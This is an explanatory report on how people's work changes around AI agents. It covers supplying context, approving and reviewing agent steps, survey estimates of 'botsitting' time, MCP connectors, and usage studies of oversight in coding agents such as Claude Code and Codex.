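# How human work changes between AI agents and the people and systems that supply and use their data

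## What do people do between an AI agent and those who supply and use its data?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as search, code, email or a company's software. Businesses and public bodies use agents to write programs, answer customers and handle office paperwork. An agent usually depends on invoices, messages, records and instructions from elsewhere, and a person or another system has to receive what it produces. People do much of the work in between. They carry information to the agent, check its output, approve steps and chase whatever is missing. Agents are now taking on some of this work too, which is changing these people's jobs.

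Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and notes that even leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents by their independence, and Anthropic by a language model's control over its own steps and tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes agents by their common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

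For the people around an agent, how it differs from a chatbot matters more than its exact definition. A chatbot user writes a prompt and gets an answer. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes that user as still responsible for coordinating the work, making the decisions and following up. An agent can build the prompt, interpret the response and start the next action itself.

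A data producer is a person or system that supplies what an agent works on, such as a customer, a supplier, a clerk or a database. A data consumer is a person or system that uses what the agent produces. The pipeline is the sequence of steps from producer through one or more agents to consumer, including the steps people do. The same person or system can be both producer and consumer. For instance, an accounts system supplies the record of an order and later stores the payment.

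*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) argues that in small and medium-sized companies, much of the real work happens between software systems. Employees search for information, copy data, compare records, prepare replies, trigger approvals and record what happened. These tasks vary too much for older software robots that repeat fixed steps, and a simple chatbot cannot carry them out. This is a position paper with no new field data, but the written instructions that councils and universities give their staff about invoices describe the same kind of work.

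### The jobs in the middle

A person in a pipeline can hold any of seven jobs, and often holds several at once.

- Supplying context, which is the background an agent needs to do a task properly, such as which file is final or what a customer was promised. Bandara and colleagues point out that organisations rarely write such knowledge down. Staff pick it up from daily practice and from each other.
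- Routing, or deciding where an input or output goes next and getting it there. Forwarding an invoice to the right department is routing, and so is pasting text from one window into another.
- Approving steps, which means giving permission before an agent takes them. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and for behaviour out of the ordinary. Users may add limits of their own, such as a price above which the agent must ask.
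- Reviewing output, which means checking finished work before or after someone uses it. IMDA gives the case of PwC Singapore, a professional services firm where three agents draft sections of internal reports. Staff who know the subject check each draft for accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on it.
- Handling exceptions, the cases that an agent cannot or may not settle. For an agent that answers customers, Koch and Wellbrock would send every complaint, legal threat, price exception and personal-data request to a person, along with anything the agent is too unsure about.
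- Following up after an output is delivered or found incomplete: asking for missing data, answering questions, correcting errors.
- Answering for the result, which means explaining it to whoever it affects and putting it right if it is wrong.

An organisation can hand parts of the first six jobs to software, but both IMDA and Koch and Wellbrock hold that it cannot hand over the last. IMDA holds that the organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Koch and Wellbrock apply the same principle to invoices, where an agent may prepare the validation but the finance department is responsible for the booking and the payment. They add that a reviewer needs time, criteria, access to the evidence, training and the authority to reject an output, and without these is "formally responsible but practically powerless".

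### A disputed invoice in three arrangements

Before an organisation pays a supplier, its accounts staff usually compare three documents. In what the City of Southlake in Texas calls a three-way match, the supplier's invoice must agree with the purchase order, which authorises the purchase, and the receiving record, which gives the quantity that arrived.

Suppose a council orders 40 office chairs at £50 each, £2,000 in all. The chairs arrive, and the supplier sends an invoice for £2,300. The supplier is the data producer. The consumers are the accounts system, which has to record the right amount, and the budget holder, the manager whose budget pays for the chairs. A clerk works between the producer and the consumers. The budget holder's inbox contains an email in which the supplier's sales representative promised to hold the £50 price until the end of the month.

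When an invoice exceeds the order, staff settle the difference without any AI. Essex County Council's *Managing suppliers' invoices* describes a notice that goes out in these cases. If staff do not accept the higher price, they dispute it with the supplier and ask for a credit note, which cancels all or part of the charge. If they accept it, they amend the order, which then returns to the budget holder for approval.

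Someone also has to follow up on a disputed invoice until it is resolved. At Imperial College London, the person who placed the order leads the dispute and tells the accounts team how it ended. The University of Glasgow's *Invoice Approval* (2019) lets an approver "park" an invoice, with a written comment, while the department that ordered the goods requests and chases the credit note. At Texas State University, the department emails the accounts team after the dispute is resolved, giving the original invoice number, the correspondence about the dispute, the resolution and the corrected invoice. Most of this work is routing and follow-up, and deciding whether to pay the extra £300 is a small part of it.

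In the simplest arrangement with AI, the clerk carries everything in and out of a chatbot by hand, and the clerk and the budget holder make every decision. The clerk opens the invoice, the order and the delivery record, pastes them in and asks for a comparison. The chatbot finds the discrepancy of £7.50 a chair. It has no access to the budget holder's inbox, so the clerk asks the budget holder whether anyone agreed to a new price, obtains the sales representative's email and pastes that in as well. The chatbot drafts a letter of dispute. The clerk corrects it, decides to send it and copies it into an email. If no answer comes within a week, the clerk has to remember to write again. When the credit note arrives, the clerk enters it in the accounts system and the budget holder authorises the £2,000.

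In a second arrangement, connectors (software links between the agent and other programs) link an agent to the accounts mailbox and the accounts system, and the agent asks for approval at each step. The agent picks up the invoice, fetches the order and the delivery record, and finds the £300 difference. It proposes to dispute the invoice and attaches a draft email. The clerk adds the promise about the price and approves, and the agent sends the email. When the supplier returns a credit note, the agent matches it to the invoice and proposes to record it, and the clerk approves again. The agent prepares the payment, and the budget holder releases it. The agent moves every document except the one from the budget holder's inbox, but the clerk and the budget holder still decide each step.

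Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a commercial product that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor, suggests how to classify the cost and drafts a purchase document for review. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* assigns the checking to a human "agent supervisor". When the agent creates a record for a new vendor, the supervisor reviews it, and the vendor stays blocked until a responsible person releases it. The supervisor can also confirm or change the invoice details, but how much of this happens depends on the customer's settings and on the agent's confidence in its suggestions. A customer can therefore require approval at every step or choose looser checks. Koch and Wellbrock sketch an agent that also compares the invoice, order and receipt, drafts a note on any discrepancy and prepares the booking. They would forbid it to change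 the company's master data or to release a payment above a set amount.

In the third arrangement, agents do the processing, checking and following up, and a person sees only exceptions. One agent compares the documents and drafts the dispute. Another checks the draft against the order before it is sent. If the supplier does not answer within seven days, an agent sends a reminder. If the supplier then issues a credit note for £300, an agent matches it, records it and pays the £2,000 without anyone at the council looking at the case. People decided how to handle such cases earlier, when they wrote the general rules: dispute any price above the order, accept a credit note that brings the total back to the order, and pay without asking up to a fixed limit.

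Suppose the supplier writes back that the budget holder agreed to the higher price by telephone, but no system has a record of the call. The agent passes the case to the clerk with the documents attached, and the clerk rings the budget holder. If the claim is true, somebody amends the order and the budget holder approves it at £2,300. If it is false, the clerk tells the agent to continue the dispute. The clerk's work is reduced to one phone call and a judgement, and it depends on context the agents had no way to find.

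Organisations can mix these arrangements according to risk. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, which sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

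### Which parts of the work are automated

A single ranking from less automated to more may not suit the three arrangements, because a designer can automate some functions more than others. Engineers long ranked automation on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced that ranking with four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They reasoned that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it, and meant the scheme to help designers decide what to automate and how far.

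Applied to the invoice, the scheme gives this picture:

| Function | Chatbot | Agent with approval at each step | Agents with exceptions to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Clerk finds and pastes every document | Agent reads the mailbox and accounts system; clerk adds the promised price | Agents read both systems and write to the supplier; clerk supplies what no system holds |
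| Analysing it | Chatbot compares what the clerk pasted | Agent compares the documents | One agent compares, another checks |
| Choosing an action | Clerk and budget holder | Agent proposes; clerk or budget holder decides | Agents apply rules that people wrote; clerk and budget holder decide exceptions |
| Carrying it out | Clerk sends, chases and records | Agent sends and records after approval | Agents send, chase, record and pay within a limit |

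A chatbot automates much of the analysis but almost nothing else, so a clerk can use a very capable one and still spend the day copying and pasting. Connecting the agent to the mailbox and the accounts system automates most of the work of acquiring information and carrying out decisions, but people still make the decisions. In the third arrangement, the agent also makes decisions, but only in ordinary cases.

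The four functions do not fit this work perfectly. A dispute goes through them several times, because each reply from the supplier is new information, and follow-up mostly means starting the cycle again. None of the four covers being accountable for the result.

The same AI model could be used in all three arrangements. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy, meaning how far its developers design it to operate without its user, is a design decision separate from its capability. An agent that scores well on tests still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Designing an agent to run with less supervision does not establish that it is good enough to do so.

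### Acting before the agent proceeds, or watching it

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the agent's activity logs and switch it off. The word "approver" can mislead here, because the clerk who approves every step of the invoice dispute is closer to their operator, while the clerk who sees only exceptions is closer to their approver.

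An agent must wait for an approver to act before it takes a consequential step, but it can continue without any action from an observer. This difference matters throughout any pipeline. Sheridan and Verplank's scale already separated the two. At its fifth level, a computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at its sixth, it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts.

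Policy documents use related terms. The European Commission, presenting its expert group's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, names human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as approaches to oversight. datacraft's *Human oversight* gives short definitions inspired by the EU's. Human-in-the-loop means a person intervenes in every decision. Human-on-the-loop means people intervene in the design and monitor the system as it runs. Human-in-command means people oversee the system and its wider effects and can decide when and how to use it. In ordinary usage, "human in the loop" often covers any human involvement, so it helps to ask what the person can stop.

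People who watch an AI agent can have more or less power to intervene. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines oversight as monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. It treats the period before an output takes effect as the critical one. Feng and colleagues' observer can intervene only by switching the agent off. IMDA's version of the role may amount to an audit after the agent has finished.

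If the clerk in the example goes on leave for a week, an agent that needs approval at each step can't send the letter to the supplier until the clerk returns or a colleague steps in. The agents in the third arrangement still send the letter, match the credit note and pay. But if the accounts mailbox received a forged invoice that matched a real order, the clerk might find out only from the log, after the agents had paid it.

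## How do people carry information to and from agents today?

When the council clerk uses a chatbot to check an invoice, most of the work is fetching documents, pasting them in and copying the answer out. Office workers who use AI do the same with reports, customer emails and program code. They have to because the AI system lacks access to the information, the context to use it properly, or the authority to send the result on.

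### Why a person ends up as the carrier

An agent with no link to the accounts system or the mailbox can work only on what someone gives it. Workday's *New Research Reveals the Reason Work Feels Harder Than It Should* attributes much of the copying and pasting in offices to AI tools that have no direct access to a company's core data and processes. Workday sells business software with AI built in, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the clerk's case illustrates the problem clearly.

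An agent that can open two versions of a contract may still lack the context to tell which one the customer signed. A person who explains this once may have to explain it again the next day. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of people doing scholarly work with AI, highlights that the AI does not retain from one session to the next what it and the person have established together. The study distinguishes this from ordinary coordination between colleagues, which can be laborious but does not start from nothing each day.

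Even when an agent has everything it needs, a person may still have to pass on its messages because the agent lacks the authority to send them. For example, a council's agent can write a letter to a supplier, but the council may want a member of staff to send it.

The remedy depends on which of these is missing. The IT department can supply access, somebody who knows the work has to write down the context, and a manager has to decide what the agent may do alone.

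### One handoff from start to finish

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial analyst who uploads last quarter's numbers to an AI assistant late on a Friday, skims the summary and sends it to the chief financial officer. On Monday, three of the figures do not match the spreadsheet, which the analyst never opened. Suppose a more careful analyst does the same job in October 2026, using a chatbot that is not connected to the company's systems.

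1. Finding the file. The shared drive holds two workbooks for the third quarter. One gives revenue of £4.2 million and the other £3.9 million.
2. Finding out which is right. The file names don't help, so the analyst messages a colleague in finance, who explains that the department restated the quarter two weeks ago. The lower figure is correct.
3. Preparing the file. Company rules keep salaries out of the chatbot, so the analyst saves a copy and deletes the salary sheet.
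4. Explaining the task. The analyst uploads the copy and types that "Q3" means July to September 2026, that the amounts are in thousands, and that the chief financial officer wants a comparison with the budget.
5. Correcting the draft. The chatbot compares the quarter with the previous year, because the budget is in another file. The analyst finds that file, uploads it and asks again.
6. Checking. The analyst compares every number in the new draft with the workbooks.
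7. Reformatting. The chatbot returns four paragraphs and a table, but the chief financial officer expects one slide in the company's template. The analyst copies the table across, repairs the columns, rounds the figures and cuts most of the text.
8. Sending it and handling the reply. The analyst emails the slide with a line about the restatement. The chief financial officer writes back to ask why marketing went over budget, and the analyst takes the question to the chatbot. In a new conversation, that means uploading and explaining everything again.

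If the agent were connected to the shared drive, the analyst would not have to upload files, and if it could also open the template, it could do most of the reformatting. Neither change would have revealed the restatement, which the analyst learned about from a colleague.

### How much time it takes

The Work AI Index is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate how many hours this work takes. Hinds and colleagues surveyed 6,000 people between December 2025 and January 2026 (3,000 in the United States, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and 1,500 in Australia). All worked at least 30 hours a week, mostly on a computer. The researchers also interviewed AI leaders and analysed anonymised usage data from customers of Glean, the software company whose institute published the Index.

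They call the work of making AI usable "botsitting", and their respondents reported an average of 6.4 hours of it a week.

| Part of the work | Hours a week | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding context | 2.3 | Giving the AI background it does not have |
| Supervising output | 2.2 | Reading answers for errors and omissions |
| Debugging | 1.7 | Rewording prompts, adding context, trying another model |
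| Other | 0.2 | Cleaning up after AI, moving text between tools |

Respondents spent 37% of their time with AI on botsitting, 36% on producing work with it, and 27% on learning the tools and building agents. Those shares imply about 17 hours a week with AI, which is a lot even for people who work at a computer.

Many respondents also carry information between AI tools. Among AI users, 77% used more than one tool in a week and 33% used four or more. Sixty percent sometimes ran the same prompt through several tools because the first answer was not good enough. Hinds and colleagues name the number of tools as the biggest cause of botsitting, ahead of the amount of AI use, but their published figures do not establish that ranking. Heavy users were 111% more likely than light users to report frequent botsitting, while people with several tools were 35% more likely to report it.

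In the survey, 41% of respondents said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they could not explain if asked, although recipients usually assume that the sender can answer questions about it. The share was 24% among people who used AI for less than a fifth of their working time and 54% among those who used it for half or more. The Index gives the example of a junior software engineer who submits a thousand lines of AI-generated code. The build breaks overnight, and a senior colleague spends half the next morning untangling code that nobody on the team can explain.

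### How far to trust the hours

The 6.4 hours come from people's own estimates. Crick (2026), in *Botsitting*, warns that respondents may misremember or classify the same activity differently, so the figure is no substitute for independently measured working time. The sample also leans towards heavy AI users. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that it over-represents senior staff and technology companies compared with the whole workforce, and about a third of the respondents worked in IT.

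Glean sponsors the institute that published the survey, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. Glean sells a tool that searches a company's internal information, so a finding that AI lacks context is good for its business. In the survey, 53% of respondents said their AI systems could not access critical information they need for their jobs. These respondents were about twice as likely as the others to pass on work they could not explain (54% against 26%). But respondents whose AI could access the information spent only 9% less of their AI time on botsitting. On a total of 6.4 hours, that would save about half an hour a week. Access may not have caused even this difference, since a well-run company may have both better data and better working habits.

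The definition is a bigger problem, because it combines useful work with waste. Hinds and colleagues count verifying a high-stakes answer and adding expert knowledge as productive botsitting, and reloading the same background into a second tool as unproductive. They judge the productive share to be small but don't quantify it, and the categories in their breakdown mix the two. The 2.3 hours on context, for instance, include both the expert's explanation and the repeated pasting. Respondents who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent more of their AI time on botsitting than low achievers did (40% against 33%). They were also more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the past month (79% against 64%). An employer that tried to eliminate the 6.4 hours would cut some of the checking that makes the output safe to use.

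Crick and his co-authors use "botsitting" more narrowly, to mean the unplanned and often hidden work that appears when an organisation's plan for oversight proves incomplete. They exclude planned oversight, which has assigned responsibilities and time set aside for it. By their definition, the clerk who approves each step of the invoice dispute under a written procedure is not botsitting, but the analyst who has to find out from a colleague that the numbers have changed probably is.

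The Index also reports that AI saves workers about 11 hours a week, and suggests that botsitting uses up much of the gain. Official figures suggest that 11 hours is high. In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) survey asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter put the saving at under an hour and 31% at one to two hours. The bureau surveyed workers of all kinds and Glean surveyed full-time computer workers, which may explain some of the gap. The bureau's question did not cover the time people spend carrying information.

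### Other estimates

Workday's survey comes closer to measuring how much time people spend carrying information. It covered 6,100 AI users in personnel, finance, IT and operations at organisations with at least 500 employees. Brenner's *The Hidden Cost of Disconnected AI* reports that one in five lost more than seven hours a week to moving information and reconciling data between systems. Among the 2,400 UK respondents it was one in four, and HR Grapevine's *'Copy/paste economy'* (2026) reports that these hours include copying information between applications, reconciling conflicting data and feeding context into AI tools by hand.

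This is hard to reconcile with the Index, in which copying between tools is part of a category that takes 12 minutes a week. The two surveys probably count different things. Workday's hours include moving data between any two business systems, much of which people would have to do even without AI. A third company, Zapier, which sells software for linking applications, asked more than 1,100 American AI users only about fixing AI output. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that 58% spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing it.

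Workday's regional results also suggest that better access may not be enough to solve the problem. Organisations in Australia and New Zealand were the most likely to have built AI into their core systems (30.8%), yet their employees were also the most likely to spend significant time moving information between systems (89%). Brenner argues that AI has to run inside a workflow, where it can handle the routing and approvals, and that employees still have to move the information themselves when AI is placed beside the workflow. That may be right, but Workday sells a workflow platform, and the 30.8% was already supposed to describe AI embedded in core systems.

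Glean, Workday and Zapier all sell products meant to fix the problem they measured, and they relied on people's own reports of how they spend their time. It seems safe to conclude that many office workers who use AI spend hours each week supplying, checking and moving information. The average could be well above or below 6.4 hours.

### An old kind of work

In 1988 the sociologist Anselm Strauss used the term "articulation work" for the scheduling, adjusting and reconciling that a project needs but that are not its substance. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* recounts how the idea became important to researchers who study how people work together through computers. Articulation work has no deliverable of its own, so an analysis that lists people's tasks tends to miss it. For example, the analyst's message to a colleague in finance took a minute and settled which figure was right, but it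 would not appear in any job description. Schmidt and Bannon, reviewing the field's first 25 years in 2013, observed that as tools improve, the effort of coordination moves elsewhere instead of disappearing.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, argues that a chatbot can reduce the effort of writing a first draft but add the work of checking its quality and tracing where the content came from. Someone has to decide when an output is good enough to reuse, when to pass a question to somebody else and when to consult another source. These decisions are harder where staff move between several languages and rely on local knowledge.

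In *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, Cal Newport doubts that AI created the problem. He points out that he described much the same overhead in a book published in early 2024 that does not mention AI. Email, Slack and video conferencing had already led people to underestimate the time they lost switching between tools, and he thinks AI magnifies an existing fault. None of the vendors' figures compares workers with the same workers before they had AI, so the surveys cannot show how much of the work of carrying information is new.

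### What a connector does

A connector gives an agent access to another system without a person in between. Many developers build connectors on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host is the AI application that a person uses, and a server is a program that offers data or functions from another system, such as a file store or a database. The host runs a separate client for each server to maintain the connection.

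If the analyst's company set up an MCP server for its shared drive, a request for the third-quarter figures would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst signs in and grants the AI application access to the drive. MCP follows the conventions of OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account. The protocol does not require this step, but Model Context Protocol strongly recommends it for servers that handle emails, documents or databases.
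2. The client requests a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool needs. A tool for finding reports might need a quarter and a year.
3. The language model picks the tool from its description and fills in "Q3" and "2026". The client sends this call to the server.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result as text, structured data or a link to a file. If the call fails, it returns an error message, which the model can often use to correct the call and try again.
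5. The model reads the result and either answers the analyst or calls another tool.

The analyst has not downloaded, uploaded or pasted anything. Some companies already get many queries from agents. In Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of its July 2026 version, the software company Honeycomb reports that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its product each month. People may never have run some of those queries by hand, so the figure does not directly measure how much work agents save.

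### What a connector leaves out

Suppose the search returns both workbooks, one with revenue of £4.2 million and one with £3.9 million. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server label a result with its intended audience, a priority score and the date of the last change, but no field records which of two sources is authoritative. The date may even mislead, because if somebody fixed a heading in the old workbook yesterday, it is now the newer file. A server can also declare the format of its results, which lets the client confirm that revenue is a number, but both figures would pass that test.

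Hinds and colleagues make a similar point about their own analyst. They argue that a connector could fetch every third-quarter number but could not, on its own, identify the final version, establish which year "Q3" referred to or alert the model to the restatement. The company can design the tool to require a year. Finance can remove the old workbook from the drive, or add a line to the tool's description explaining that restated figures replace earlier ones, which the model will receive whenever it looks up the tool. But someone in finance has to make the decision, write it down and keep it up to date. A colleague therefore takes on maintenance work so that the analyst doesn't have to keep asking the same question, much as Schmidt and Bannon would have expected.

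Developers have started to call the systematic collection of such background "context engineering". *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of how professionals prompt AI tools at work, cautions that any benefit from context engineering depends on existing workplace practices and how well the tools fit them. The programs its participants used alongside ChatGPT and Claude included a clipboard manager.

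The Index describes a scheduling agent, Leo, that had good access but poor context, so its users had to supply information it lacked and repair its mistakes. Benjamin, a consultant, signed up for Leo, which emailed his contacts and booked meetings itself. He had to block out lunch and travel time so that Leo would not book over them, and he had to introduce Leo again in every new email thread. When a fault caused Leo to send three duplicate invitations to a client he had been courting for months, Benjamin spent the rest of the day apologising. After a year, most of Leo's users were arranging their important meetings themselves.

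Connectors also leave open what an agent may do with its access. The MCP rules recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before carrying out operations, but the protocol does not prescribe how an application should involve its user. Since July 2026, servers have been able to pause a call to get a missing detail or a confirmation without holding a connection open. The database company Supabase plans to use this to check with the user before a query deletes data or a new project incurs a cost.

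Some of these checks may not need a person each time. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a draft standard under which software would compare the details of each tool call with a company's policy before the tool runs. The policy could let the analyst's agent email the slide to the chief financial officer but not to anyone outside the company. Someone at the company would still have to write the policy and decide whether the auditors count as outside.

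## How does the work change from approving steps to directing agents?

Even when connectors transfer the files, somebody has to decide what an agent may do alone and when to step in. Most of the evidence on these decisions comes from programming, because programmers took up agents earlier than most office workers and their tools keep detailed logs. It suggests that heavy users approve fewer individual steps and put more of their effort into stating what they want, choosing between approaches and correcting the agent's work.

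### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and from agents its customers had built. In each turn of a Claude Code session, the user writes a request and the agent works until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. During the study, the agent asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings.

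People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Both rates can rise together because refusing permission and interrupting are two ways to stop the same mistake. If an agent is about to delete a test file that a programmer still needs, a programmer who approves every step can refuse when the agent asks, but one who has switched off the requests has to notice and stop the agent mid-turn. Approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks grow. Among the agents that customers had built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected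 human involvement where there was none.

Few people leave the agent alone for long. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from 25 minutes in the autumn, but that cutoff had fallen somewhat by February.

Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The two halves of this table are separate lists of the most common causes.

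| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
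| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People mostly supply choices, context and access here. The clerk in the invoice dispute supplied context by adding the price that the sales representative had promised. The 11% for approval probably leaves out automatic permission requests, which do not end a turn, so it understates how often people had to approve something.

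Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have learned to trust the agent, but the agent also improved. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that more capable agents drew fewer corrections.

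Staff intervened less often but had not stopped checking. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others light oversight.

### Are experienced users watching the agent?

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, letting it run but stepping in when it matters. The company acknowledges several other explanations, which the published figures do not rule out.

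Claude Code's default settings may explain some of the increase in automatic approval. Newcomers started with manual approval because it was the default, and some may have switched when they found the setting they would have preferred all along. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent that adapts to its user, notes that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time.

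The settings have changed since the February study. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in March in which software checks each action in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in that mode since 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another. A new user who never approves a step today may just have kept the default, so future figures on automatic approval will be a weaker measure of trust.

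The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. The study tracked accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may already have been more willing to let it run and quicker to interrupt it. Following the same people over time would help to separate this difference from the effects of learning.

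A third possibility is that experienced users set harder or longer tasks, which give them more occasions to interrupt. Suppose users stop the agent at one action in every hundred, whatever their experience. They would interrupt about 5% of turns with five actions and almost 9% of turns with nine, without being any more watchful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found an even larger difference in the number of actions, with a request setting off about five in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. That study measured knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool, so the comparison is only suggestive.

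More direct evidence on attention is mixed. In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic published these figures to justify its new default, and users may approve so many actions partly because most are harmless. Still, the difference suggests that people examine an agent's plan more critically than its individual steps. This fits with *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, which found that oversight begins while they configure the agent and plan the work.

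Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and distinguished approving an agent's actions from reviewing its finished code. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, for instance if the agent reads a file of passwords. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review. This suggests that people who grant more freedom don't generally make up for it by checking actions more carefully, though they may watch in other ways.

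Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they waited until it stopped, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of these objections.

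A log also leaves out any review that happens outside the tool, such as when a developer reads the code in another program or a colleague checks it the next day. Anthropic makes the same point about its customers' agents, some of which may have a human reviewer it cannot observe. When a turn runs without interruption, the log doesn't show whether the user was reading every line or was away.

A log also doesn't establish whether an intervention was right. A user who stops sound work and insists on something worse adds as much to the interruption rate as one who prevents a disaster. Baumann and colleagues come closer to measuring results by tracking what happens to the code. They found that 59% of the code agents produced ended up in the developers' saved versions. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code, the share was 65%. They caution that the higher share could mean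 better work from the agent or less scrutiny from the user.

Some experienced users probably watch closely and step in at the right moments. The increase in the interruption rate is weak evidence of this, because longer turns or a different set of users could also cause it.

### Several agents and stored instructions

A person who no longer has to approve every step can start a second agent while the first is working. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how often this happens in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. All of them are OpenAI employees or paid contractors. They compared individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff, using automated classifiers to analyse the data without reading users' messages.

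More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. They recorded each user's peak for the week, so someone who ran three agents at once for a minute counts the same as someone who did so all week.

| Week to 11 June 2026 | Individual customers | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
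|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used at least one skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A skill is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with software and links to other tools, that an agent can reuse. A team might write one for its monthly report so that nobody has to explain the format each time. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills, such as image generation, come with the product, so the share using instructions that they or their colleagues had written was smaller. But skills written by users and organisations contributed much of the growth, along with add-ons for documents, spreadsheets and similar work.

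Writing such instructions is meta-work, which is work on the agents themselves. Storing the instructions can reduce how often the financial analyst has to repeat an explanation. Meta-work also includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what they did.

People are also handing over larger pieces of work. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that a classifier estimated would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to represent more than an hour of human work, which suggests that people assign a broad task and then refine the result.

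OpenAI's staff are far ahead of its customers in directing agents. Nearly 29% of them ran five or more agents at once at some point during the week. They have no limits on how much AI they use, and the company offers training and encourages them to share what they learn. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available, so the differences must come from factors such as access to files, skills and ways of reviewing work. OpenAI's staff also build these systems, so other companies may not reach the same level of use by copying its arrangements.

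### Who decides what, and who succeeds

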